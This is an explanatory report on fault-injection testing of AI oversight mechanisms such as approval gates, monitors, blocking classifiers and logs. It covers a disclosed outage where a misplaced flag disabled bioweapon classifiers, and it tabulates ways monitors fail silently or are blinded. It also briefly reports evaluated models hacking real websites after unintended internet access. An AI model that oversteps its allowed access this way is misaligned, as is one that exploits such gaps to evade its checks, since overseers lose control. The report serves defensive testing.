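# Fault-Injection Testing of AI Safety Mechanisms: Where, How Often and When to Corrupt, and What the Results Show

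## What fault injection is, and why safety mechanisms need it

Fault injection tests a system by breaking part of it on purpose and watching what the rest does. A tester may force a wire to the wrong voltage, flip a bit in memory, cut a message in half or shut down a server, and then record whether the system keeps working correctly, raises an alarm or fails. Engineers first used the method on computers that had to keep running after a component failed, and later on railway signalling, reactor controls and large websites.

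AI developers now run components with a similar duty. A safety mechanism is a component meant to detect, block or report unsafe behaviour by an AI system, such as a classifier that stops a chatbot from giving out a recipe for nerve gas, or a second model that reads through an agent's actions and flags the odd ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists both asynchronous monitoring, which means reading the records afterwards, and blocking interventions, including sandboxes, reviews of code changes and blocking classifiers. A model's trained habit of refusing bad requests may well make the system safer, but it doesn't count as a safety mechanism here because it is a property of the model itself, so a tester has no separate part to break.

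### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who work on dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures, using definitions that Algirdas Avižienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr put into their standard form in 2004. A fault is a cause, such as a worn-out chip, a mistake in a settings file or a line of wrong code. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, such as an incorrect number in memory. A failure is wrong service that someone outside the system could observe.

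A fault may never cause an error, as when a bug is in a line of code that never runs. An error may also never cause a failure, as when the program overwrites a wrong number before using it. Testers call an injected fault masked when it has no effect on the outcome.

Whether an event is a fault or a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. When a memory chip returns the wrong value, the event is a failure of the chip but a fault in the computer that contains it. A test plan therefore has to define the system and the service it should provide before anyone can count failures.

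### The approval gate

Take an AI agent that looks after a company's servers. Before it does anything it has to propose the action and wait. An approval gate stands between the proposal and the servers and handles one proposed action per step. It has five parts:

1. The evidence feed gathers what one would need to judge the action: the proposed command, the agent's instructions and its recent history.
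2. The monitor, usually another model or a classifier, takes in that evidence and gives a suspicion score, say between 0 and 1.
3. The decision rule turns the score into a verdict. A simple rule holds any action that scores above 0.7.
4. The enforcement gate carries out the verdict, by passing the command on to the servers or by keeping it back.
5. The log records the proposal, the score and the verdict. With it goes a watchdog, a component that checks at intervals whether another component is working (here, whether the monitor still answers).

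Suppose the agent proposes to delete a set of backups, which an instruction early in its history forbids. A recent settings change makes the evidence feed pass on only the last 500 words, so the monitor never receives that instruction. The setting is the fault. The errors are the shortened history in the monitor's input and the resulting score of 0.2, where the full history would have produced 0.9. The failure occurs when the enforcement gate lets the deletion through. This is a silent failure, meaning a wrong result with no error or alert. Nothing crashed, the monitor responded to the watchdog on time, and the log shows a normal entry for an approved action. If the agent had proposed only harmless actions, the setting would have changed no verdict and the fault would have stayed masked.

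For a cruder fault, such as a monitor that stops responding, the designer must choose whether the gate fails open and lets actions through unchecked, or fails closed and holds them.

### From chip pins to cloud servers

The method grew out of a problem with spare parts. A computer with two processors, either of which can do the whole job, ought to be far more reliable than a computer with one. Say each processor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying during a flight. If the switch to the spare always works, the computer fails only when both processors die, which happens about once in a million flights. In 1969 W. G. Bouricius, W. C. Carter and P. R. Schneider, at IBM, gave a name to the catch. They called it coverage: the probability that the system handles a fault correctly, given that the fault occurred. With *p* for the chance that one processor dies and *c* for coverage, the computer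 fails with probability

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).

For *p* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.99 this comes to about 2.1 in 100,000. The spare would make the computer a thousand times as reliable if every switch to it worked, but when one switch in a hundred fails, the improvement drops to about 48 times. Processors fail too rarely for anyone to measure *c* by waiting, so testers have to cause the failures deliberately.

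Engineers first injected faults by forcing wrong voltages onto the pins of chips. By the end of the 1980s, Jean Arlat and colleagues at LAAS, a laboratory in Toulouse, had built a tool for this called MESSALINE. They tried it on several systems, including part of a computerised railway interlocking, which prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes for trains. Other groups injected faults using software. FIAT, a tool from Carnegie Mellon University, corrupted the memory of programs directly, which needs no probes and reaches states that can't be accessed through the pins.

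In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, also at IBM, proposed a related method for measuring how well software testers find bugs, which was to plant known bugs in a program before testing it. If the testers find *s* of the *S* planted bugs and *n* real ones, the program probably had about *n* × *S*/*s* real bugs. For example, if they find 40 of 50 planted bugs and 60 real ones, the estimate is 75 real bugs, so 15 remain. This works only if the planted bugs are about as hard to find as the real ones, but obvious bugs are much easier to think of than subtle ones, and fault injection has the same weakness.

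Nuclear regulators turned to fault injection for a reason that applies almost unchanged to AI. A reactor protection system has to shut the reactor down when readings go out of bounds. Because this seldom happens, a plant could in principle run smoothly for years with protection that no longer works, so a clean operating record is weak evidence that the protection works. As American plants moved from analogue to digital equipment, researchers at the University of Virginia developed a method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission of assessing digital control and protection systems by injecting faults into them. The commission published it in 2012.

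Chaos engineering is the branch of fault injection that most software engineers know. Around 2010, when Netflix was moving its service onto rented cloud servers, its engineers wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shut down servers at random during working hours, while customers were streaming. The practice later became a proper experiment. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, which at Netflix was the number of streams customers start per second. They predict that it will hold steady, inject the fault, and check whether the measure drops.

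That measure is no use for a safety mechanism, because its failure can look like better service to users. Customers complain when a streaming server dies and nothing takes over. But when a blocking classifier dies and fails open, users get every answer they ask for, perhaps a little faster.

### What accuracy tests leave out

Developers test their safety mechanisms mostly for accuracy. They run a classifier on requests that people have already labelled harmful or harmless, and count the misses and false alarms. Red-teamers attack the system by looking for phrasings that the classifier misses. Both kinds of test vary the inputs and leave the mechanism intact. In fault injection, the tester deliberately corrupts the mechanism and may use ordinary inputs.

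Suppose the classifier runs on a share *a* of harmful requests and catches a share *r* of those. With no other safeguard, the system stops *a* × *r* of all harmful requests. An accuracy test measures only *r*, which makes no difference if *a* is zero. With invented values of *r* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.9, the system stops 85.5% of harmful requests. Raising *r* to 0.99, which could take months of work, increases that to 89.1%. Closing the route that skips the classifier, so that *a* = 1, increases it to 95%.

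Attackers may well see it the same way. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) guesses that anyone who claims to have got around Anthropic's classifiers has quite possibly avoided them altogether, without finding a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguard).

Making safety mechanisms reliable is partly a matter of ordinary software quality, which good engineers can handle without a special method. But ordinary software tests mostly confirm that a part works when the parts around it work. Testing an approval gate also means checking whether the log stays accurate when the enforcement gate fails, which requires breaking the enforcement gate.

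### The Anthropic classifier outage

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an outage in which *a* was zero, on one set of platforms, for eleven months.

The mechanism is meant to keep Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic describes a layered design in which real-time classifiers block uses of concern, and more powerful offline classifiers look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. Some users may work with models whose output these classifiers do not restrict, so the system needs a setting that marks who is exempt.

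The fullest press account is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges, about 400,000 a day. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations rather than only score a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors could not have screened out even less capable threat actors. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a vendor job that gave this access, such as red-teaming.

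The cause was a single flag that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It was also set on the contractors' traffic, where it turned off both blocking and logging. Anthropic said the traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". 吕 (2026) explained in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that this is why normal monitoring missed the gap for almost a year. Anyone who wanted to know what the contractors had asked had to go back to the raw transcripts.

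The fault was the presence of the flag on the contractors' traffic. The flag itself may be sound when used to exempt internal staff. The error was the resulting state of the system, in which 50,000 outsiders counted as exempt. What counts as a failure depends on what the classifiers are supposed to do. If they are supposed to check every exchange, they failed about 133 million times. If they are only supposed to stop harmful answers, they failed only where such an answer got out, which may never have happened. The first definition is better for a safety mechanism, because leaving a system unprotected is a failure even if nobody takes advantage of it.

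In terms of the approval gate, one setting disabled both the enforcement gate and the log. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together for one reason. Layered defences are especially exposed to it because their value depends on the layers failing separately. Offline classifiers can catch what real-time classifiers miss, but only if they receive the traffic.

A watchdog might also have missed the failure. The platforms had blocked nothing since the safeguards were first introduced, so there was no healthier block rate to compare against. Zero blocked requests is also close to what 50,000 well-behaved contractors would produce. But red-teamers were working on the same platforms, and some of them had harmful requests to make. Anyone counting should have found zero blocks among the red-teamers strange, unless everyone assumed they were supposed to get the model without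 safeguards.

After learning of the gap, Anthropic ran one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, on every human turn from the period, with a prompt to flag harmful biological content. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who use the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had potential for both good and harmful use.

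This is only partly reassuring, because reading the flagged transcripts shows how many flags were false alarms but not how many bad conversations Sonnet 5 missed. Mills's planted bugs would help here, and the red-teaming sessions are close to a set of them. The red-teamers know which sessions sought dangerous biology, so the share of those that the model flagged would give a rough catch rate. The 378 it flagged mean little without the total number of such sessions.

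Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. thezvi is less sure that short conversations are safe in general, since a person stuck on one step of making a weapon may need only one good answer. If the review was right that nobody on the platforms was seriously asking for such help, this disagreement matters more for future outages than for this one.

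The discovery led Anthropic to believe there is "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and it says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps. Its own record supports this concern. Anthropic's first report of this kind, its *Risk Report* (2026) of February, came out while the classifiers were still off, and the company now admits it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In April an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for direct access to its models. The key made Mythos Preview, one of its most capable models, accessible for about two weeks with no biological classifiers blocking its output. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route had already been open for several weeks.

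thezvi adds a case from Anthropic's evaluations, in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. What bothers thezvi is not so much that such mistakes happen as how long they last and how widely they apply.

An outsider's tip exposed one of these gaps, and a competitor's accident exposed another. Fault injection lets testers look for such gaps without waiting for a tip or an accident, although a tester could have found the gap involving the flag only by thinking to set the flag on the wrong traffic.

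## Choosing where to inject and what to corrupt

A test campaign begins with a fault model, a list of the corruptions the tester will inject, with their locations, rates and schedules. Anthropic's contractor flag shows why the locations matter.

An injection point is a place in the system where the tester introduces a corruption. For the approval gate, a reasonable starting list would be:

| Part | Corruption | What it imitates | What it would reveal |
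|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence feed | Missing: leave out the agent's instructions | A length limit or a lost message | Whether the gate notices incomplete evidence |
| | Late: deliver the history after 30 seconds | An overloaded database | Whether the gate waits, gives up or decides without it |
| | Stale: supply last week's permissions | A saved copy that nobody refreshed | Whether anything checks the age of the evidence |
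| | Malformed: rename a field in the record | A software update | Whether an unreadable record counts as suspicious or harmless |
| | Plausible but wrong: change the folder name in the command | A mix-up between two agents' records | Whether the gate compares the command it judged with the command it runs |
| Monitor | Missing: return no score | A crash or an expired password | Whether the gate fails open or fails closed |
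| | Malformed: return "high" in place of a number | A new model version | How the decision rule treats a score it can't read |
| | Plausible but wrong: lower every score by 0.3 | A retrained monitor with a different scale | Whether anyone tracks the usual spread of scores |
| Decision rule | Inverted verdict | A swapped label in new code | How soon someone notices |
| | Shifted threshold: 0.95 in place of 0.7 | A temporary change that became permanent | Whether anyone reviews changes to settings |
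| Enforcement gate | Missing: ignore holds for one group of users | An exemption on the wrong traffic | Whether any other record shows the unchecked actions |
| | Late: apply the hold after the command has run | A time limit shorter than the monitor's response time | Whether the gate really waits for a verdict |
| Log and watchdog | Dropped log entry | A full disk | Whether anyone compares the log with what the servers did |
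| | Stale: repeat the monitor's last healthy signal | A status page that has frozen | Whether the watchdog checks the monitor or only its reported status |

None of these needs an attacker.

### Wrong evidence that looks right

Software can easily detect a missing or malformed record, but wrong content is harder to catch. The best evidence for this comes from tool-using agents, which, like monitors, have to make decisions based on data they don't produce themselves.

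*AgentCheck* (2026) presents a program, placed between an agent and its tools, that alters what the tools return. Its developers tested 12 faults on five agent set-ups. For faults that affected how the tools ran, the agents passed an average of 8.6 to 10 tests out of 10, depending on the fault, compared with 4.2 to 5.2 for faults that affected the quality of the data.

The size of the error matters too. In *ChaosLLM*, Iannillo gave agents five small problems, such as splitting a restaurant bill, and corrupted the tools they could use. When a tool returned obvious garbage, the agents still got the right answer in 37 of 45 runs, apparently by ignoring the tool and solving the problem themselves. When the result was only slightly off, they were right in 20 of 45. Nearly all the other runs ended in a wrong answer with no sign of trouble (24 by the paper's table, 26 by its text). So a tester who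 feeds an approval gate only scrambled evidence will probably overestimate how well the gate works, and a small change, such as altering one folder name, is a better test.

Stale evidence is difficult to handle because all of it was once true. In *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store facts about a user along with validity data, which records which facts still hold. They corrupted only the validity data and left the facts unchanged. In one example, a user has two items on a to-do list. Removing the validity data for one item hides it from the model, which then gives an incomplete list even though the item is still stored.

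One study tested models from six providers with missing, stale, flipped and conflicting data. It applied these four corruptions to 731 test questions, in 2,080 combinations. Scores dropped by 18 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. Stale data lowered scores the most for every model, by 32 to 58 points, and conflicting data the least, by 3 to 8.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating their averages as a general ranking of corruptions, so the averages don't establish that testers should try stale data first. Many questions allowed only some of the corruptions, so the averages come from different sets of questions. On the 351 questions that allowed both stale and missing data, stale data lowered scores by 12 to 14 points more than missing data did. No question allowed both stale and flipped data, so the study can't show which of those is worse.

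The score is also rough, and on one of the three datasets it agreed with a separate assessment for only 60 of 96 answers. In a smaller sample with more careful scoring, corruption lowered the score by 41 points on one dataset and 31 on another. Corruption therefore does reduce performance, but the exact amount is uncertain. For an approval gate, the closest equivalent is a permission that the operator has withdrawn but that is still listed as valid in the evidence feed.

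### Damage inside the monitor

A tester can corrupt only the monitor's inputs and outputs, or can also corrupt its internal parts, which makes sense when the monitor is small enough to examine part by part. The largest study of internal faults in this report concerns hardware malware detectors, which are small classifiers on a chip that read counts of processor activity and flag suspicious programs. They do a similar job to a language model that reads an agent's history, but they are far simpler.

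In *Silent Blindness* (2026), Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Shabani Kamran and colleagues counted 5,585,493 possible fault locations across 140 versions of these detectors and simulated 453,174 faults. Each fault either froze one decision at a fixed value or flipped one bit of a stored number. They ran the damaged detector on the same 7,400 samples as the healthy one. They called a fault critical if the share of malware caught fell by at least 5 percentage points, and silent if that share and the false alarm rate both changed by less than 0.1 points.

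Across the 128 versions whose simulations finished, an average of 5.7% of faults were critical in detectors built as decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests, compared with 14.3% in detectors that mostly add up weighted numbers. The trees had about 70 times as many places for a fault to occur, so the number of places is a poor guide to how likely a fault is to be critical.

Random choice is also inefficient. One tree had 3,910 fault sites, of which 3.9% were critical. A tester picking sites at random would need about 76 picks for a 95% chance of hitting a critical one. Starting at the top would be quicker, because a fault in a tree's first question caused an average loss of 19.5 points, while faults more than ten levels down caused almost no loss. The approval gate's decision rule is like that first question because every verdict depends on it, even though it may be a single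 line of code.

About 70% of the faults in trees were silent. Silent faults aren't necessarily masked, because a damaged detector could miss one kind of malware, catch more of another and keep the same totals. The results also come from simulations of the detectors' logic, so they show what each fault would do if it happened, but not how often it happens in real chips.

### Between the score and the action

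Even a monitor that works correctly has no effect if the system doesn't act on its output. In NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots, one detector flagged forbidden text, but its result wasn't connected to the decision to block, so the text went through.

Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, confirmed 18 cases of this kind in 11 groups of software projects. Liao started from bugs that developers had already repaired rather than injecting faults. For each bug, Liao sent the same marker, such as the name of a banned tool, through the versions before and after the repair, using only the part of the software that the repair had changed. Liao checked whether the monitor received the marker and, where the case involved a decision, whether the right action followed. A case counted only if the old version failed and the new one passed.

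In five cases, the important information was attached to a part of the message that the monitor didn't rely on. In another five, the monitor's result never reached the decision, as with NeMo. In four, the same event had two descriptions and the monitor used the wrong one. For example, a message's text could look harmless while the attached tool request did not. In the last four, the software accepted a new kind of input, such as images or live streaming, that the monitor didn't cover.

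These counts don't show how common such failures are, because Liao went looking for likely candidates. A check of 55 randomly chosen code changes confirmed none, and a later check of 300 recent changes, with rules fixed in advance, confirmed one more. But the cases are useful for choosing injection points, since the software otherwise kept running normally. Liao compared different kinds of test on five of them, and ordinary functional tests passed every time. In the NeMo case, checking only that the detector had matched would also have missed the problem.

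A tester should therefore corrupt the connections between parts as well as the parts themselves. For the approval gate, this could mean discarding a high score before it reaches the decision rule, or moving the agent's command into a field that the monitor doesn't read.

Faults in the decision rule vary in how easy they are to notice. If the rule inverts every verdict, it holds all the harmless actions, and people will complain within minutes. But raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.95 changes the verdict only for actions that score between those numbers, and there may be very few of those in a week. Unless the tester includes actions in that range, the fault will stay masked and the test will appear to go well.

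A dropped log entry matters only later, when someone needs to reconstruct what the agent did. A tester can delete entries to see whether staff notice the loss by comparing the number of approved commands in the log with the number the servers ran. The second number has to come from the servers' own records, because a count kept by the gate may be wrong for the same reason as the log.

### The human reviewer

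Many systems send doubtful cases to a human reviewer, who can also fail. Testers can check the reviewer by mixing seeded cases, which are harmful proposals with a known right answer, in with the ordinary ones. Airports have tested screeners this way for decades. Their X-ray machines can add fake images of weapons to pictures of real bags, and the share that screeners catch gives an estimate of the share of real weapons they would catch.

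That estimate is probably too high, because seeding makes dangerous cases more common. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who gets a seeded case every hour may be much more alert than one who hasn't seen a harmful proposal since last year. Seeded cases also have the same weakness as Mills's planted bugs, which is that the obvious ones are the easiest to write.

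The point where the seeded case enters determines what the test covers. If the tester puts it straight into the reviewer's queue, it tests only the reviewer. If the tester submits it as a proposal from the agent, it also tests whether the system passes doubtful cases on to a person at all. This routing is worth testing because three of Liao's 18 cases involved software that ran past a point where it should have stopped or taken a different route. Either way, the system needs a second block behind the reviewer so that a mistaken approval doesn't delete any real backups. The reviewer's screen must not reveal which cases have that block.

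A tester can also corrupt what the reviewer receives, for instance by cutting the summary short or burying the case among 200 false alarms. It's best to run these tests separately from the plain seeded cases. Otherwise, when a reviewer approves something harmful, nobody can tell whether the judgement or the evidence was at fault.

### Narrowing the list

Even this short list allows more combinations than anyone will test. To choose among them, a tester can trace a single action from the agent's proposal to the server and write down every program, setting and password that the check depends on. The tester then does the same for the log entry and marks whatever appears on both lists. A fault in any of these shared items could disable blocking and logging together, as happened with the contractor flag, so they belong near the top of the test plan.

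In *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied a thorough version of this approach to RAVEN II, a research robot for remote surgery. They began with almost 1,500 accident reports from the US Food and Drug Administration and defined the hazards to avoid, such as an arm moving to the wrong place. They worked backwards from each hazard to the commands that could produce it, then to the possible causes of those commands. This gave them 45 scenarios to simulate, with faults in 25 locations.

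The robot's software checks the motor commands and continuously sends a signal to a separate safety processor. If the software detects an unsafe command, it stops the signal, and the processor triggers an emergency stop. But the signal and the motor commands travel through the same unmonitored USB boards. When the researchers corrupted commands on the boards, the arms jerked hard enough to break cables. When they corrupted the status coming back, the software wrongly registered the hardware as stopped and stopped sending its signal, which made the hardware actually stop. Most of the hazards that the robot's safety mechanisms failed to detect came from faults in communication through these boards.

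An approval gate could have similar shared dependencies. The monitor and the log might use the same login, or the same AI model might both score actions live and review the records afterwards.

Incident records are useful because they contain faults that nobody would have thought of. But they include only failures that someone noticed, and there are still very few public records for AI oversight. Repaired bugs like Liao's are another source of faults. A tester can also derive several faults from one incident. For example, if an exemption was applied to the wrong traffic, the tester could also try an exemption that should have expired and one that a new account inherits because someone copied an old account's settings.

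### Two published fault lists

Ready-made lists of faults exist for AI agents, and two of the longer ones are instructive for what they leave out.

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 fault types for teams of agents. Eight occur within one agent and affect its planning, memory, reasoning or use of tools. They include lost memories, invented facts and wrong tool choices. The other seven affect how the agents are set up, instructed or connected, and include contradictory instructions and messages that loop among agents.

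AgentChaos, a toolkit for developers, offers 65 configurations but only six basic faults: an error, a timeout, an empty response, a cut-off response, garbled text and the wrong format. Each fault can affect either the text a model returns or its request to use a tool, on any of four schedules, which makes 48 configurations (6 × 2 × 4). The other 17 are eight compound scenarios, such as replaying an old response, and nine "positional" ones. Comparing 65 with 15 is therefore misleading, because most of the 65 are the same six faults with different targets or schedules.

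The lists also suit different purposes. AgentChaos mostly damages the delivery of a response, which takes little compute and is easy to repeat. MAS-FIRE more often damages the meaning, using a second language model to write convincing errors. These errors are closer to the "plausible but wrong" rows for the approval gate, but they are less uniform. Quiet faults can be worse than obvious ones even with AgentChaos. AgentChaos reports that agents noticed crashes and tried again, while cut-off responses did the most harm, and attempts to diagnose them succeeded only 4.3% of the time.

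Neither list includes an inverted verdict, a shifted threshold, a misplaced exemption, a dropped log entry or a dead watchdog. AgentChaos corrupts traffic between a program and the language model it calls, so it could break a monitor that is a language model but couldn't reach the decision rule or the log. Both projects also score their tests mainly by whether the agents complete their tasks, so an approval gate that approves everything would score extremely well.

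The closest MAS-FIRE comes to an oversight fault is "Blind Trust". In one of the systems tested, a judge agent checks another agent's answers to questions about tables. Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust those answers unconditionally and then planted errors in the reasoning behind them. With GPT-5, the system completed 6% as many tasks as it had without faults. With DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, the figure was 71%, because the judge often disregarded the corrupted instruction. A more obedient monitor may be easier to disable in this way, so the monitor's own instructions are worth including among the injection points.

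*When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the approval gate, because one of its ten faults overrides a guardrail so that a request it should block goes through. Language models were given the records of faulty runs and asked which fault had occurred. The best model identified the fault correctly 24.8% of the time, and the overridden guardrail remained almost impossible to identify, even with a record of a normal run for comparison. This is unsurprising, because the record shows a guardrail approving a request, and a reader must know what the policy forbids to see that the approval is wrong.

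### Checking that the fault reached its target

If an injected fault never reaches its target, the run can look like a success. In 45 of Iannillo's test runs, the agent had a tool that hung indefinitely. It still produced the right answer in 15 of them, but it never called the tool in any of those 15. These runs show that the agent could do without the tool, but not how it copes with a hang. Jia and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding tasks without tool calls from their tool tests.

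*EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often injected faults created the intended hazard. It injected faults into simulated robot arms, for example by making an object slippery or delaying one arm. It distinguished between requesting a fault, confirming that it took effect and confirming that the robot met the hazard. The records confirmed that the fault took effect in all 1,600 runs, but the robot met the intended hazard in only 1,230 (76.9%). For example, a fault in handing an object from one arm to the other can't create its hazard if the robot drops the object first. The share of runs in which the robot met the hazard ranged from 51.5% for overridden gripper commands to 100% for badly timed handovers.

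The robots broke a safety rule in 699 runs, which is 43.7% of all runs but 56.8% of those in which the robot met the hazard. The higher figure is the better guide to how the robot handles the hazard, because the robot often failed before reaching it, and including those runs makes it look safer.

Removing the target object from the robot's instructions led to 166 hazards and 67 violations in 200 runs, and swapping the objects' roles led to exactly the same numbers. This could be a coincidence, or the wording may have had little effect on how the robot moved.

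In 78 of Liu and colleagues' 2,080 combinations, the corruption didn't change the text that the model received. Scores fell by an average of 1.3 points in those combinations, compared with 26 points in the rest.

For an approval gate, the tester needs to confirm that the test requested the fault, the injector applied it, the corrupted value reached the intended part, and the agent proposed something unsafe while the fault was active. The last condition is easy to forget, but if the agent proposes only harmless actions, even a gate that fails open when its monitor has stopped working will make no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues built a similar check into their benchmark, counting a guardrail as overridden only if the record showed it passing a request that broke the policy. When a run lacked the expected sign of its fault, they repaired the injector instead of discarding the run.

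Delays are harder to confirm. When Zhang and colleagues delayed messages between agents by 15 seconds, the measured difference ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower, because the agents' working time varied so much. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) report that a one-second delay to one message slowed a team of programming agents by an average of 59 seconds, but a median of only 6.6 seconds. Small delays may well lead to much longer ones, but some of that average could be ordinary variation between runs.

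Labeling injected faults makes these checks easier. The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) marks each corrupted response so that testers can tell injected faults from real ones in the logs. In a test of an approval gate, the monitor must not receive that label, because a language-model monitor could treat it as a hint.

The injector can also cause faults of its own. Alemzadeh and colleagues first tried injecting faults with a debugger, which briefly pauses the program. The robot's control software has to finish its calculations every millisecond, and the pauses alone made the instruments shake, so the team had to build those faults into the program instead. Similarly, if an injector added half a second to every call to the monitor, the tester would be studying the effects of the delay as well as those of the planned fault.

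## Setting the corruption rate

Once a tester can confirm that a fault reaches its target, they decide how often to inject it. Reports tend to give the rate as a single percentage, but "5% corruption" can mean several things. Suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks of 20 steps each. The approval gate checks every step, and the injected fault is a suspicion score that is too low.

| Quantity | What "5%" would mean here |
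|---|---|
| Corruption rate | Each step has a 5% chance of a low score |
| Share of tasks hit | Five of the 100 tasks contain at least one low score |
| Dose (faults that fired) | The injector's log shows low scores at 100 of the 2,000 steps |
| Share of components corrupted | One of 20 copies of the monitor always scores too low |

If 100 tasks each get 20 monitor scores and 5% of all scores are corrupted at random to low values, the average task gets one low score. About 36 tasks get none, 38 get one and 26 get two or more. If instead one copy of the monitor in 20 is faulty and each task stays with one copy, the average is the same, but five tasks get 20 low scores each and the other 95 get none. A gate that can recover from an isolated low score will handle most of the 64 tasks affected by random corruption, but perhaps none of the five assigned to the faulty copy.

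Real faults can be just as concentrated. Anthropic's contractor flag switched off the classifiers for every exchange on one set of platforms and left them on everywhere else, so an average failure rate across all traffic would have been wrong for both groups.

An experiment on verifiers suggests that how faults are grouped matters even when the corruption rate is fixed. A verifier is a program that marks a language model's answers during training. Like a monitor, it judges the model's output, but its mistakes affect what the model learns rather than what the model is allowed to do. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, had a model write several Python programs for each problem, ran three tests per program, and flipped an average of 10% of the test results. The trained model scored 0.852 when they flipped results one at a time and 0.883 when they flipped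 all the results for a problem together, compared with 0.884 when they flipped none. When every result is flipped for one problem in ten, the other nine still train the model in the right direction. Only two training runs had separate flips, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Corrupting messages between agents requires two rates, one for the share of an agent's messages to corrupt and one for the share of lines to corrupt in each of those messages. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) set these separately in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. If a fifth of all lines are wrong, the errors could be spread across every message or fill one message in five. They also corrupted one agent at a time, which is half of a two-agent team but only a fifth of a five-agent team.

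### Why long tasks look fragile

With a corruption rate of *p*, a single step escapes the fault with probability 1 − *p*. If the steps are independent, all *n* steps escape with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one fault is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each step is corrupted independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one fault in a task of *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.05, this is about 10% for a two-step task, 64% for a 20-step task and 92% for a 50-step task.

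Suppose a gate fails in half of the tasks that contain a fault, whatever their length. It will fail in about 5% of the two-step tasks and 32% of the 20-step tasks. The gate fails more often in long tasks only because they have more chances to draw a fault, but a chart of these results would seem to show that it handles long tasks badly.

To compare the two fairly, the tester can fix the share of tasks hit, *q*, and work back to the rate:

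*p* = 1 − ⁿ√(1 − *q*).

Hitting 10% of tasks takes a rate of about 5.1% per step for two-step tasks and 0.53% for 20-step tasks.

Gupta's *ReliabilityBench*, published in January 2026, shows how large the difference can be. It tests tool-using agents on office and shopping tasks, and its medium setting injects faults into 17.5% of tool calls. Without faults, the scheduling tasks took an average of 2.1 tool calls and the travel tasks 5.4. By the formula, about a third of the scheduling tasks would encounter at least one fault, compared with about two-thirds of the travel tasks. The travel tasks were also harder. Without faults, agents passed 87.5% of them and all of the scheduling tasks, so a comparison under faults would have to allow for differences in both difficulty and exposure to faults.

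Some of a long task's extra exposure to faults also occurs in service, though. *BEC* (2024), a study of bit errors in processors, notes that if two programs do the same job on the same hardware, the slower one is more susceptible because there is more time for a fault to occur. So a tester who wants to know how often long tasks will fail in service should keep the rate per step constant. To test whether length itself weakens the gate, it is better to keep the share of tasks hit by a fault constant.

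The same arithmetic applies to users. In August 2025, a bug began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that the bug affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at the peak, but about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were affected at least once. Even at a steady 0.8%, someone who sent 45 requests would have had a 30% chance of hitting the bug, if the errors were independent. The company says it at first found users' complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

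### Choosing the levels

A sweep should start at a corruption rate of zero, because systems fail even when nothing is corrupted. An injector can affect the results just by being present, so it's worth measuring zero twice, once with no injector and once with an injector installed but idle. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* did this for MCP-Injector, a program that sits between agents and their tools. Across six combinations of model and agent software, the idle injector changed the average task score by at most 0.55 points out of 10, in no consistent direction, and added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per tool call.

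The next levels should be near the field rate, how often the fault occurs in real use. Testers seldom know this rate. MCP-Injector chooses faults in the proportions found in 57,240 discussion threads from public tool projects. This gives a realistic mix, in which 71% of faults are explicit error messages, but testers can't tell from it how often a tool call fails.

Even a known field rate may be too low to test directly. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 steps, only about one in 500 runs of 20 steps will contain it. It makes more sense to force a fault into every run and use the field rate later to estimate the risk.

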